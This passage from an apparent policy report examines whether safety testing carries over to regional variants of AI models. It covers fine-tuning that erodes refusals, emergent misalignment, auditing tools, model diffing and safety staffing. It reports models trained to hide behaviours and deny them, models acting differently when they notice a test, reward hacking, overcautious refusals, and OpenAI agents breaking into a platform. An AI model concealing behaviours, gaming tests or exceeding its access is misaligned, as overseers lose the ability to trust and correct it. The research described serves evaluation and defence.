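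| Gemma-3 27B, SEA-LION v4 27B | 90.2% | 89.2% |

Two regional versions were safer than their originals and one was slightly less safe. The average for the 9-billion-weight model combines a large gain with a small loss. On prompts about local culture that native speakers wrote in local languages, its share of safe answers rose from 72.1% to 81.3%. On general harmful prompts in the same languages, it fell from 91.8% to 90.1%. A developer that checked only the general prompts would have missed the gain on the local ones.

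Several things could explain why the SEA-LION models did better than Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3. Chae and colleagues note that the published descriptions of those two models document no safety measures. Their tests also used deliberate attack templates, while the Southeast Asian prompts were mostly plain requests. Several SEA-SafeguardBench researchers have ties to AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, although that wouldn't explain why their newest model scored below its original.

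Adapting the shared model can make it safer or less safe. The shared model's refusal rate poorly predicts the variant's, and the error is likely to be largest in the local language.

### Ability carries over better than willingness

The evidence mostly supports the view that test results carry over to a variant when they measure what the shared model can do, but not when they measure what it is willing to do.

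In Domingues's experiments, six of the eight models' scores on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following changed by less than two percentage points, though these models' behaviour often changed a great deal. The other two models lost about six points. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in general ability and changes in compliance. Typhoon was much easier to attack than the original Llama, but it averaged 61.4% on Chae's exam questions in six languages, against Llama's 62.0%.

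Nordic-Llama3 is the exception, averaging only 48.9%. Its largest losses were in Chinese, Korean and Thai, and it did no better than the original in Norwegian. Heavy retraining on one group of languages can evidently damage abilities in others. An earlier test of the original model for dangerous abilities would then overstate what the variant can do, which is a safer error than understating it.

This evidence is indirect, because the experiments tested ordinary knowledge, not whether a model retained knowledge of how to make a nerve agent after training on Thai. Domingues and colleagues did include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and found the smallest changes there (a Δ of at most 0.18). But they measured whether the model gave harmful answers, which depends on both its knowledge and its willingness to answer. Still, regional training data rarely contain weapons research,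 so a variant is unlikely to have much dangerous knowledge that the shared model lacked.

The distinction matters most for how a developer argues that a model is safe. An argument that the model doesn't know enough to help with a weapon probably still holds for the variant. But if the developer is relying on the model to refuse despite having the knowledge, the refusals have to be tested again, because regional post-training may have undone them. A variant that is better at the local language may also make the same dangerous knowledge available to more people.

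Honesty belongs in the same group as refusals, but it needs a separate test. Schreiber and Goldstein measured truthfulness with a standard set of questions about which people often hold false beliefs. After training on insecure code, models became less truthful in 13 training runs and more broadly misaligned in seven. Both happened in only five runs, so testing for one problem would often have missed the other.

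There is much less evidence about how a model behaves when only its system prompt changes, and the fine-tuning experiments can't supply it.

These results don't fit a single fraction, such as the half of findings that survived post-training in the earlier example of 1,000 hours spent red-teaming a shared model. Nearly all the testing for dangerous abilities may still hold for a variant, while the testing of refusals in the local language may be of little use until someone repeats part of it.

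### Methods that preserve safety during fine-tuning

Much of this damage is avoidable. The simplest remedy is to keep showing the model safety examples while it learns the new task. Alssum and colleagues got their best overall results with a version of this called dark experience replay. Before fine-tuning, they stored 250 harmful requests together with z, the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next piece of text. During fine-tuning, they minimised

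(error on the new task) + λ·‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the changing model's scores for a stored request x, and λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. The second term grows whenever the model drifts from its earlier response to a harmful request. Attack success after the maths training fell from 66.0 to 0.5%.

This protection lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 24.8% to 22.0% and made the model overcautious. In a harder version of the experiment, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% without replay. A national school app using such a model could refuse a fair number of legitimate questions about drugs or wars.

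A second method, learning without forgetting, needs no stored safety examples. It penalises the model when its internal activity on the new data drifts from that of the safe version. The method caused less overcaution, but it failed when a fifth of the training data was harmful, and 55.6% of attacks succeeded.

Bach and colleagues' remedy is to leave out the training examples with large gradients. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row and averaged the results over the stages. This method also needs no safety data, so it would suit a local partner that doesn't have the developer's. But it is less thorough than replay, and computing the gradients adds 51% overhead to training.

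For emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training earlier. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, the model at some point had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. A customer who fine-tunes through a company's interface may not be able to stop partway, but can lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Neither method should give much confidence when the training data are close to the harm itself. With the medical advice, early stopping never avoided misalignment without giving up more than a tenth of the task.

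| Method | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of safety examples (Alssum and colleagues) | Attack success 66.0 → 0.5% | 2.8 points of maths accuracy; more needless refusals |
| Learning without forgetting (Alssum and colleagues) | 66.0 → 2.7% | 4.4 points of maths accuracy; fails if much of the data is harmful |
| Leaving out high-gradient examples (Bach and colleagues) | 36.7 → 10.2%, 44.2 → 18.3% and 16.6 → 6.0% in three models | 51% more computing |
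| Lower learning rate, GPT-4o (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Removed 76.5% of the misalignment | 2.3% of task performance |

Developers still need to test the result of any of these methods. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) describes a way to filter risky examples out of multilingual training data. The filtering reduced harmful answers overall, but results got slightly worse in a few languages, and a developer would have to test each language to know which.

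Remedies can also hide a problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on three practical remedies for emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only in response to particular triggers, including ordinary prompts, so standard tests could easily miss it.

### From small open models to a frontier developer's variants

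Most of these numbers come from open models with at most 8 billion weights, which researchers fine-tuned cheaply and often without safeguards. A frontier developer's national variant would differ in several ways, most of which should help.

The developer's main advantage is its own safety data. When OpenAI post-trains a model for a government, it can mix in safety examples or repeat the safety training afterwards. The makers of Typhoon had Llama's weights but presumably not Meta's safety data. The 66% figure also comes from a model that academics had given one short course of safety training, far less than a commercial model receives. Commercial services usually have filters around the model as well.

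Using a larger model is a less dependable protection. In Hawkins's experiments, the models with 3 or 4 billion weights changed less than those with about 1 billion, but Schreiber and Goldstein found the most emergent misalignment in the largest models. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, was clearly susceptible, although the training data in that case were deliberately bad.

Newer models may be more robust. The two most recent models in Domingues's comparison, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were also the least affected. Qwen3.8's near-perfect result may partly reflect the training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights and left much of this model's unusual architecture untouched. More thorough post-training might have changed it more. That explanation doesn't apply to Gemma-4, whose Δ for deception was still 0.43.

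So the global version of ChatGPT's refusal scores may not apply to the UAE government's version, but that doesn't mean the UAE version is less safe, let alone that it answers two thirds of harmful requests. OpenAI could answer much of the question by running its existing refusal and honesty tests on both versions, in English and in Emirati Arabic, and publishing all four sets of scores.

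## What can be reused: automated tests and interpretability tools

Examining a second variant costs far less than examining the first, because rerunning an existing test takes mostly computing. Later variants cost about as much as the second, because each needs some work from people who know the country, and repetition doesn't make that work much cheaper.

### Running one audit on every variant

Petri is an automated auditing tool that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user in a conversation of several turns with the model under test, and supplies any documents or tools the scenario needs. A judge model scores each transcript for deception, flattery and other unwanted behaviour, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic says that testing a new idea about a model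 this way takes "only minutes of hands-on effort".

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives the size of a full run. Two auditor models each play 181 scenarios, which makes 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judges produce 1,086 scores. Fifty variants would need 18,100 transcripts, but nobody would have to write a new scenario. A rival tool, SimpleAudit, cuts the token cost of a run by a factor of about 1.7, according to its documentation, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models process.)

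Reading the results takes longer with more variants. If people read one transcript in twenty and spend 15 minutes on each (both figures are invented), one variant takes about four and a half hours and fifty take about 226 hours.

Testers can use the shared model's scores as a baseline for the regional variant. When the same judge scores both models, most of its errors cancel, because a lenient judge is lenient to both. According to the SimpleAudit documentation, errors from the auditor model don't cancel in the same way, presumably because the auditor reacts to each answer and the two conversations diverge.

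Automated tests will also flag some differences that are due to chance. Petri scores 38 dimensions, so testing fifty variants means 1,900 comparisons with the shared model. Even if every variant behaved exactly like the shared model, the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 95 of those comparisons. Somebody has to check those, or the developer has to set a stricter threshold and miss some small real changes.

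According to Anthropic, Petri's third version has an add-on that runs the tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. Testing variants that differ only in their system prompt requires this feature, since a test of the bare model would give the same result for every country. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The tool is open source and works through developers' customer APIs, so a ministry with API access could audit its own national version.

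### What local people still have to do

Somebody has to write test scenarios that fit each variant's country. Anthropic's staff spend most of their writing time listing behaviours that might go wrong. They then draft scenarios, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise.

Many of the revisions added specific names, places and background, because vague scenarios had led the auditor to invent implausible details. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic found that rewriting the scenarios and filtering out unrealistic auditor behaviour together reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

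An American scenario translated into Estonian could easily look fake because it mentions the wrong exam, the wrong emergency number or slang that no teenager uses. A language model can draft a local version, but someone who knows Estonian schools has to check it. For the UAE, a lawyer would also have to write down what counts as a breach of local content law before a judge model could score anything. Judge models may be weaker in local languages, as were the filters that Tasawong and colleagues tested, so someone should then compare a sample of the judge's scores with their own reading.

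People have to read transcripts as well as scores to tell whether a model has improved. After Anthropic revised its own tests, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some had missed the temptation to act, which now came later in the conversation and among mundane material.

Some local work can serve several countries. Arabic scenarios written for the UAE could be adapted for other Arabic-speaking countries by changing the legal standards and some of the dialect.

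### How often an automated auditor finds a planted fault

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well automated auditors work when they don't know how a model has been changed. Someone examining a foreign-built national version is in roughly the same position. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Most of the analysis used versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

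An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri transcripts, default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat plus a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

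The training method mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest group, whose models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly to conceal it.

In the benchmark, a program with the answer key picks out the correct guess, but a real auditor has no key. One run on each of fifty variants would yield 500 guesses, most of them presumably wrong, and people or further tests would have to check them.

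A stronger investigator would probably do better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately planted, narrow behaviours may be easier to find than accidental faults.

Critics of automated testing object that it finds only what its designers had in mind, and the Petri result supports them. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. They helped the investigator recognise models that defer too much to users, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it did worse at recognising models that withhold information to protect animals, succeeding in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. A developer that runs one old test set on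 fifty variants could find no problems in any of them and still know little about what the regional changes did.

### Comparing answers without a fixed list of faults

Model diffing partly answers this objection. It looks for differences between two models without deciding in advance which ones matter. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this using only the models' answers. They give both models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and a language model lists how each pair of answers differs. Their program groups similar differences, and a language model describes each group in a sentence. A judge model then checks these descriptions on 500 other prompts.

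The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For instance, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method also found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so on only 3.4% of the prompts, and that its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

The method failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model never stated it. The method instead detected shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training.

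So the objection still applies to the choice of prompts. Everyday requests for recipes and spreadsheets probably wouldn't reveal that a government's chatbot had adopted an official line on the monarchy. Someone who knows which subjects are sensitive in that country would have to write a few hundred questions about them. Kempf and colleagues also say that nobody has tested these methods thoroughly enough to use them alone as a safety audit.

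### Reusing a sparse autoencoder

Researchers with access to the weights can also compare the two models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that, as models become more complex, studying what changed is more valuable than analysing each new model from scratch. Earlier comparisons of this kind helped explain emergent misalignment and exposed "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when given a trigger.

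Many of these comparisons use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits a model's activity into readable features. At a chosen layer, the model's activity is a long list of numbers, x. In its basic form, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is a much longer list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

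‖x − x̂‖² + μ·Σfᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second pushes most features to zero, so that only a few are active at once and researchers can often recognise what each one stands for, such as AI regulation or computer code. (In practice, training also limits the size of the numbers in V, since the network could otherwise shrink f without making it sparse.)

Training an autoencoder for every variant would be expensive, but one trained on the shared model still works, on average, after fine-tuning. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, found that those trained on the base model did almost as well on the chat-tuned version as ones trained on that version. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), replacing a model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of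 it raised prediction error by 0.8631 for the base model and 0.8860 for the chat model, a gap of under 3%.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the result to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In its tests, the base model's autoencoders worked about equally well at every layer except the deepest. That exception fits the general pattern described in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), in which fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing mechanisms and changes the later layers most.

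An autoencoder can even remain usable after some of the model's weights are removed, which a company might do to fit the model onto smaller local hardware. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of a small Gemma 3 model. The share of activity that the original autoencoder failed to explain rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with a careful removal method, and to 7.7% with a cruder one.

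An old autoencoder can have a low average error and still miss the change that a safety tester wants to find. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on predicting the next word. If post-training taught a model something it uses only in conversations about one royal family, the old autoencoder might have no feature for it, and the average error would hardly change.

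Even a working autoencoder may not help much. In *AuditBench*, autoencoders gave the investigator little benefit overall. They did help with one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 of 16 to 8, but two methods that used only the models' text reached 15.

### Crosscoders and activation differences

A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on the original and fine-tuned models at once. It learns one list of features, each with a direction for each model. If a feature's direction in the original model has a length near zero, the feature is probably new. A tester could then study the new features and skip the shared ones.

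That shortcut can lead testers to investigate changes that never happened. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways training a crosscoder can make a shared concept look new. The sparsity penalty can shrink the original model's direction for the concept to zero even though that model uses it. The crosscoder can also assign the concept to a feature of the tuned model alone, while representing it in the original with a combination of other features.

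Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that existing versions are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, and proposes a modified version to find them. The computing required is another drawback for a developer with many variants. A crosscoder learns from a particular pair of models, so the standard method needs new training for each variant, and the fiftieth takes as much computing as the first.

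Another method, which takes less compute, subtracts one model's average activity from the other's on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave these differences to an AI agent that could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, but its answers were detailed enough to earn one of the higher grades in only 30%.

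The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace, and training on a specialist field left a partial one. Regional post-training could fall anywhere in this range. Training on a few thousand answers about one government's policies would probably be narrow enough to detect, but general training in Estonian probably would not be, and a slant mixed into it could be harder to see.

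### AI labour and headcount

As AI does more of this testing, a safety team's headcount becomes a less complete measure of its effort. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's research AI does. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of AI research and development there in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and worked with people on more than 90%. None of the work ran fully autonomously.

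The 26% covers all research and development, and safety is a small part of that. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety, as did 12% of the computing used for AI-run research. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If AI-run research used a quarter of all research computing (an invented share), it would account for half the safety computing, and a staff count would leave out much of the safety work.

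There is less evidence about how much this speeds up safety work. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance explains about 80% of the acceleration, and that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The estimate also concerns capabilities rather than safety work, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, treats it as an open question whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

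AI help is easiest to demonstrate on well-defined tasks, such as running and scoring a fixed test. AI judgement is improving too. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Headcount is therefore already a poor measure of how many tests a developer can run. Computing power is a better one. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But a company could double the computing power it uses for safety and still have nobody who can tell whether an answer in Emirati Arabic is slanted. For that work, it still makes sense to count people, as long as the count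 includes those who know the language and the law.

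## How many people do safety work, and for how many models

There seems to be no official count of safety staff at any of the largest American AI companies, and outside estimates vary widely. For OpenAI, one estimate is 15 people and another is about 200. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of safety staff. The definition matters for regional variants because a school app in Estonian may depend more on the people who maintain filters and read abuse reports than on those who study a model's internal workings.

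### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed nine AI developers for its report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked each company how many technical staff, in full-time equivalents, worked in teams focused mainly on safety research. Five companies responded, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as filters and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave headcounts.

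OpenAI's answer was soon out of date. It named Johannes Heidecke as the head of Safety Systems and listed Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks, as one of the subteams. The Index came out in July 2026. On 11 July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). After a merger like this, an outsider who counts people by team name or job title could get a different number even if nobody's work had changed.

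### Counts made from outside

The best-known count of safety staff at AI labs comes from Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. She called this "a rough estimate", and the figures here are second-hand, from Mentat's short commentary on the column, *Safety's rounding error*.

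The same commentary puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those numbers are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. The xAI figure is plausible, since the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" is undefined. A total that includes alignment research, red-teaming, policy work and abuse moderation will be much larger than one that includes only alignment research.

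*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) defines safety work more narrowly but covers more organizations. It estimates that about 600 FTEs worldwide do technical AI safety work and another 500 do non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. The technical total includes universities, nonprofits and government institutes as well as companies. Among the big developers, it counts only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

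Those three add up to 85, less than a quarter of Olson's total for four companies a few months later. Hiring is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The 2025 estimate includes only teams working full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, so it leaves out staff who do safety work part of the time. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation.

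Readers of the estimate thought the company figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the author's revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. But part of the upward revision comes from the new version's assumption that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, which inflates the figures for early years.

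Both definitions fit regional variants poorly. The narrow count omits the people who would write a filter policy for Emirati law or respond when a student in Tartu reports a bad answer. A broad count may include them, along with many people who will never work on a regional variant.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures publications instead of people. It collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model read the titles and judged how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's publications over time. OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, but Anthropic's had clearly fallen.

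Counting publications gives weak evidence about staffing. A blog post that took two people a week counts as much as one that took twenty people a year, and companies have different standards for what they publish. The author also suggests that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady as a share of its actual work while its product teams became more vocal. A team that mostly tests releases and publishes little would barely show up in the count.

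### People per release

Dividing a company's safety staff by the number of new models it releases gives a crude measure of how thinly those staff are spread. No full list of a year's releases was available for either OpenAI or Anthropic, so the release counts below are minimums based on models named in various sources.

OpenAI had at least four models in the year to early November 2026: GPT-5.5, Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in OpenAI's *Safety* news listing for 5 November. Anthropic had at least five. The Future of Life Institute describes Mythos and Fable 5, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. These counts probably miss smaller models and updates.

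The low staff figures come from the 2025 field estimate, and the high ones come from Olson's count. The high figure for Anthropic is a guess, made by subtracting 200 for OpenAI, three for xAI and 40 for Google DeepMind from the 373.

| Developer | Safety staff, low | Safety staff, high | Releases in a year | People per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | at least 4 | at most 4 to 50 |
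| Anthropic | 40 | about 130 | at least 5 | at most 8 to 26 |

Anthropic has about twice as many safety staff per release as OpenAI under the narrow definition but about half as many under the broad one, so these data don't establish which company is better staffed.

If each of the ten national projects that OpenAI first aimed for produced a version of ChatGPT, and each version counted as a release, OpenAI would have 14 releases instead of four. The number of people doing safety work per release would fall by 71%, to between one and 14.

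### Why the ratio overstates dilution

That 71% would be a poor estimate of how much scrutiny each version loses. Staff per release, like spending per variant, is calculated as if a month of work on the shared model could benefit only one product.

Much safety research isn't about any particular release. The 2025 estimate assigns each organisation to one category and puts all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability. Someone working on a better way to read a model's internal activity may help with every model the company makes for years, or with none if the method fails.

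OpenAI's answer to the survey suggests a similar mixture. Of the eight subteams and projects it listed, three seem likely to test specific models: Preparedness, dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. The others include mechanistic interpretability, automating alignment research, and work on keeping models faithful and preventing scheming. If the eight were equally large, which they surely aren't, 75 of about 200 people would be testing models, or at most 19 per release instead of 50.

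The proportion of staff who evaluate models is smaller across the field as a whole. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* classes only three organisations as evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Together they have 100 of the field's roughly 600 technical staff. Some people elsewhere test models too, but not all 600 could be assigned to check national chatbots.

The ratio of safety staff to models understates the work each model gets when the same work covers several models, and overstates it when the count includes researchers who never test a release. It also doesn't account for which languages the staff speak.

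Some people who shape regional versions don't appear in any safety count. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that jobs helping customers adopt AI grew from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's open roles within a year, and from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's. An engineer in one of these jobs might write a ministry's system prompt and be the first to see it fail. But the engineer's job is to get the product into use, so counting these engineers as testers would overstate the number of testers.

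David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That is about 3.4 a year, though he presumably had many colleagues helping with each. After leaving, he wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

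Robinson complains about time as much as staffing. If launches are close together, even a larger team may have only a few weeks to examine each model. A national version released between two major launches would have to be examined in those same weeks.

### Whether staff have kept up with releases

It is unclear from the available data whether safety staff grew faster than the number of releases, because no company has published comparable counts for two different years. Safety's share of the workforce is easier to assess.

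Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from the company's share filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). These totals don't include a separate count of safety staff. The safety staff would have had to grow 5.6-fold in those 21 months to remain the same share of the workforce.

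The wider field grew much more slowly. The author's estimate of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, a growth rate of 26% a year, and a curve fitted to the newer data gives 21%. Both rates are uncertain. The later estimate includes organisations that the earlier one missed, and treating every organisation as if it had always had its current staff makes past growth look slower than it was. One reader compared the result with data on capabilities research, which seemed to be growing by 30 to 40% a year.

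Job advertisements also suggest that most new staff work on things other than safety. Denain and Hutcheson found that in March 2026, research of all kinds made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall and roughly 50 in research, only some of which would be in safety. A single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these figures show what the companies were looking for rather than whom they employed.

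Safety's share of Anthropic's workforce has therefore probably fallen, even if the number of safety staff has risen. The number matters more than the share for regional variants, because hiring a thousand salespeople doesn't reduce the number of testers. It may give the testers more work, though, if the salespeople sell customised versions.

With so few releases a year, adding even one noticeably reduces the number of staff per release. Going from four models to five is a 25% increase, which is about how much the field's technical staff grows each year. A company whose safety team grew at that rate could add roughly one model a year and keep the same number of staff per model. Adding ten national versions to four models would require 3.5 times the staff to keep that ratio, though most versions need far less work than a new model, and AI can now do some of the testing.

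Money isn't an obvious obstacle to hiring. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and had $6.6 million in revenue per employee over 12 months. Even a hundred local testers would be a minor expense. Finding a hundred people who understand both AI safety and a particular country's law and everyday speech may well be harder than paying them.

### Outside evaluators

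Companies also rely on a few small independent organisations to test their models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four of them would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. In the 2025 estimate, the four had 94 technical staff in total: 19 at Apollo Research, 29 at Goodfire, 31 at METR and 15 at Transluce. They have probably grown since, but they also have other clients and do their own research.

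The new arrangement takes many more people than a quick test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months in total. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls during training, in evaluations and in use by OpenAI employees. Six people is nearly a third of Apollo's 2025 technical staff of 19. If all 19 did nothing else, they could complete about nine such assessments a year.

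Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because those problems arose much earlier in development. The companies that told the Future of Life Institute how long they had given any outside evaluator continuous access before a release chose "more than two weeks", although the options included more than three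 and more than five. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all limited how many queries evaluators could run, but set the limits higher than for ordinary customers.

Working more closely with one developer leaves evaluators less time for other work. OpenAI reported in the same survey that METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5, citing capacity and a wider joint pilot. If METR couldn't fit in a major new model from one of its closest partners, it is unlikely to have time for the Estonian version of an older one. Demand for evaluators is also growing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic says it will take embedded evaluators too.

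Apollo's pilot concentrates on how OpenAI develops and uses its models. Regional variants benefit to the extent that they inherit OpenAI's fixes for the problems the evaluators find. The pilot doesn't test how a variant behaves in its own language or under its own instructions.

Reviewing 50 variants separately at the depth of Apollo's pilot is not feasible. It would take 1,200 person-months, or 100 people for a year, which is more than the four organisations' combined technical staff in 2025. Spending one person-month on each variant would take about four people for a year. That is a feasible number of staff, but they would have to work in the languages of 50 countries, so people hired locally would still have to do most of the testing.

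## When a changed model is tested again

Before anyone spends even one person-month on a variant, somebody has to decide that it needs testing. Companies and lawmakers have rules for this decision, and most depend on whether the changed model has become better at something that could cause a catastrophe. Regional post-training rarely has that effect. In the fine-tuning experiments, it was much more likely to change which requests a model refused, and few of the rules depend on that.

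### The companies' own triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of the three kinds of ability it tracks, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, significant changes such as publishing the weights, and incremental updates that are unexpectedly capable.

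A footnote covers modified models. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

There is a good argument for this exemption. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the score approximates the most an attacker could get from it. If even that version can't give useful help with a weapon, whether a national version refuses 98% or 80% of dangerous requests matters little for this risk. The argument would fail if someone trained the variant on dangerous material, which regional training data rarely contain. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it hadn't fine-tuned GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to see how much better it would get at them, although it had done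 this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it publishes.

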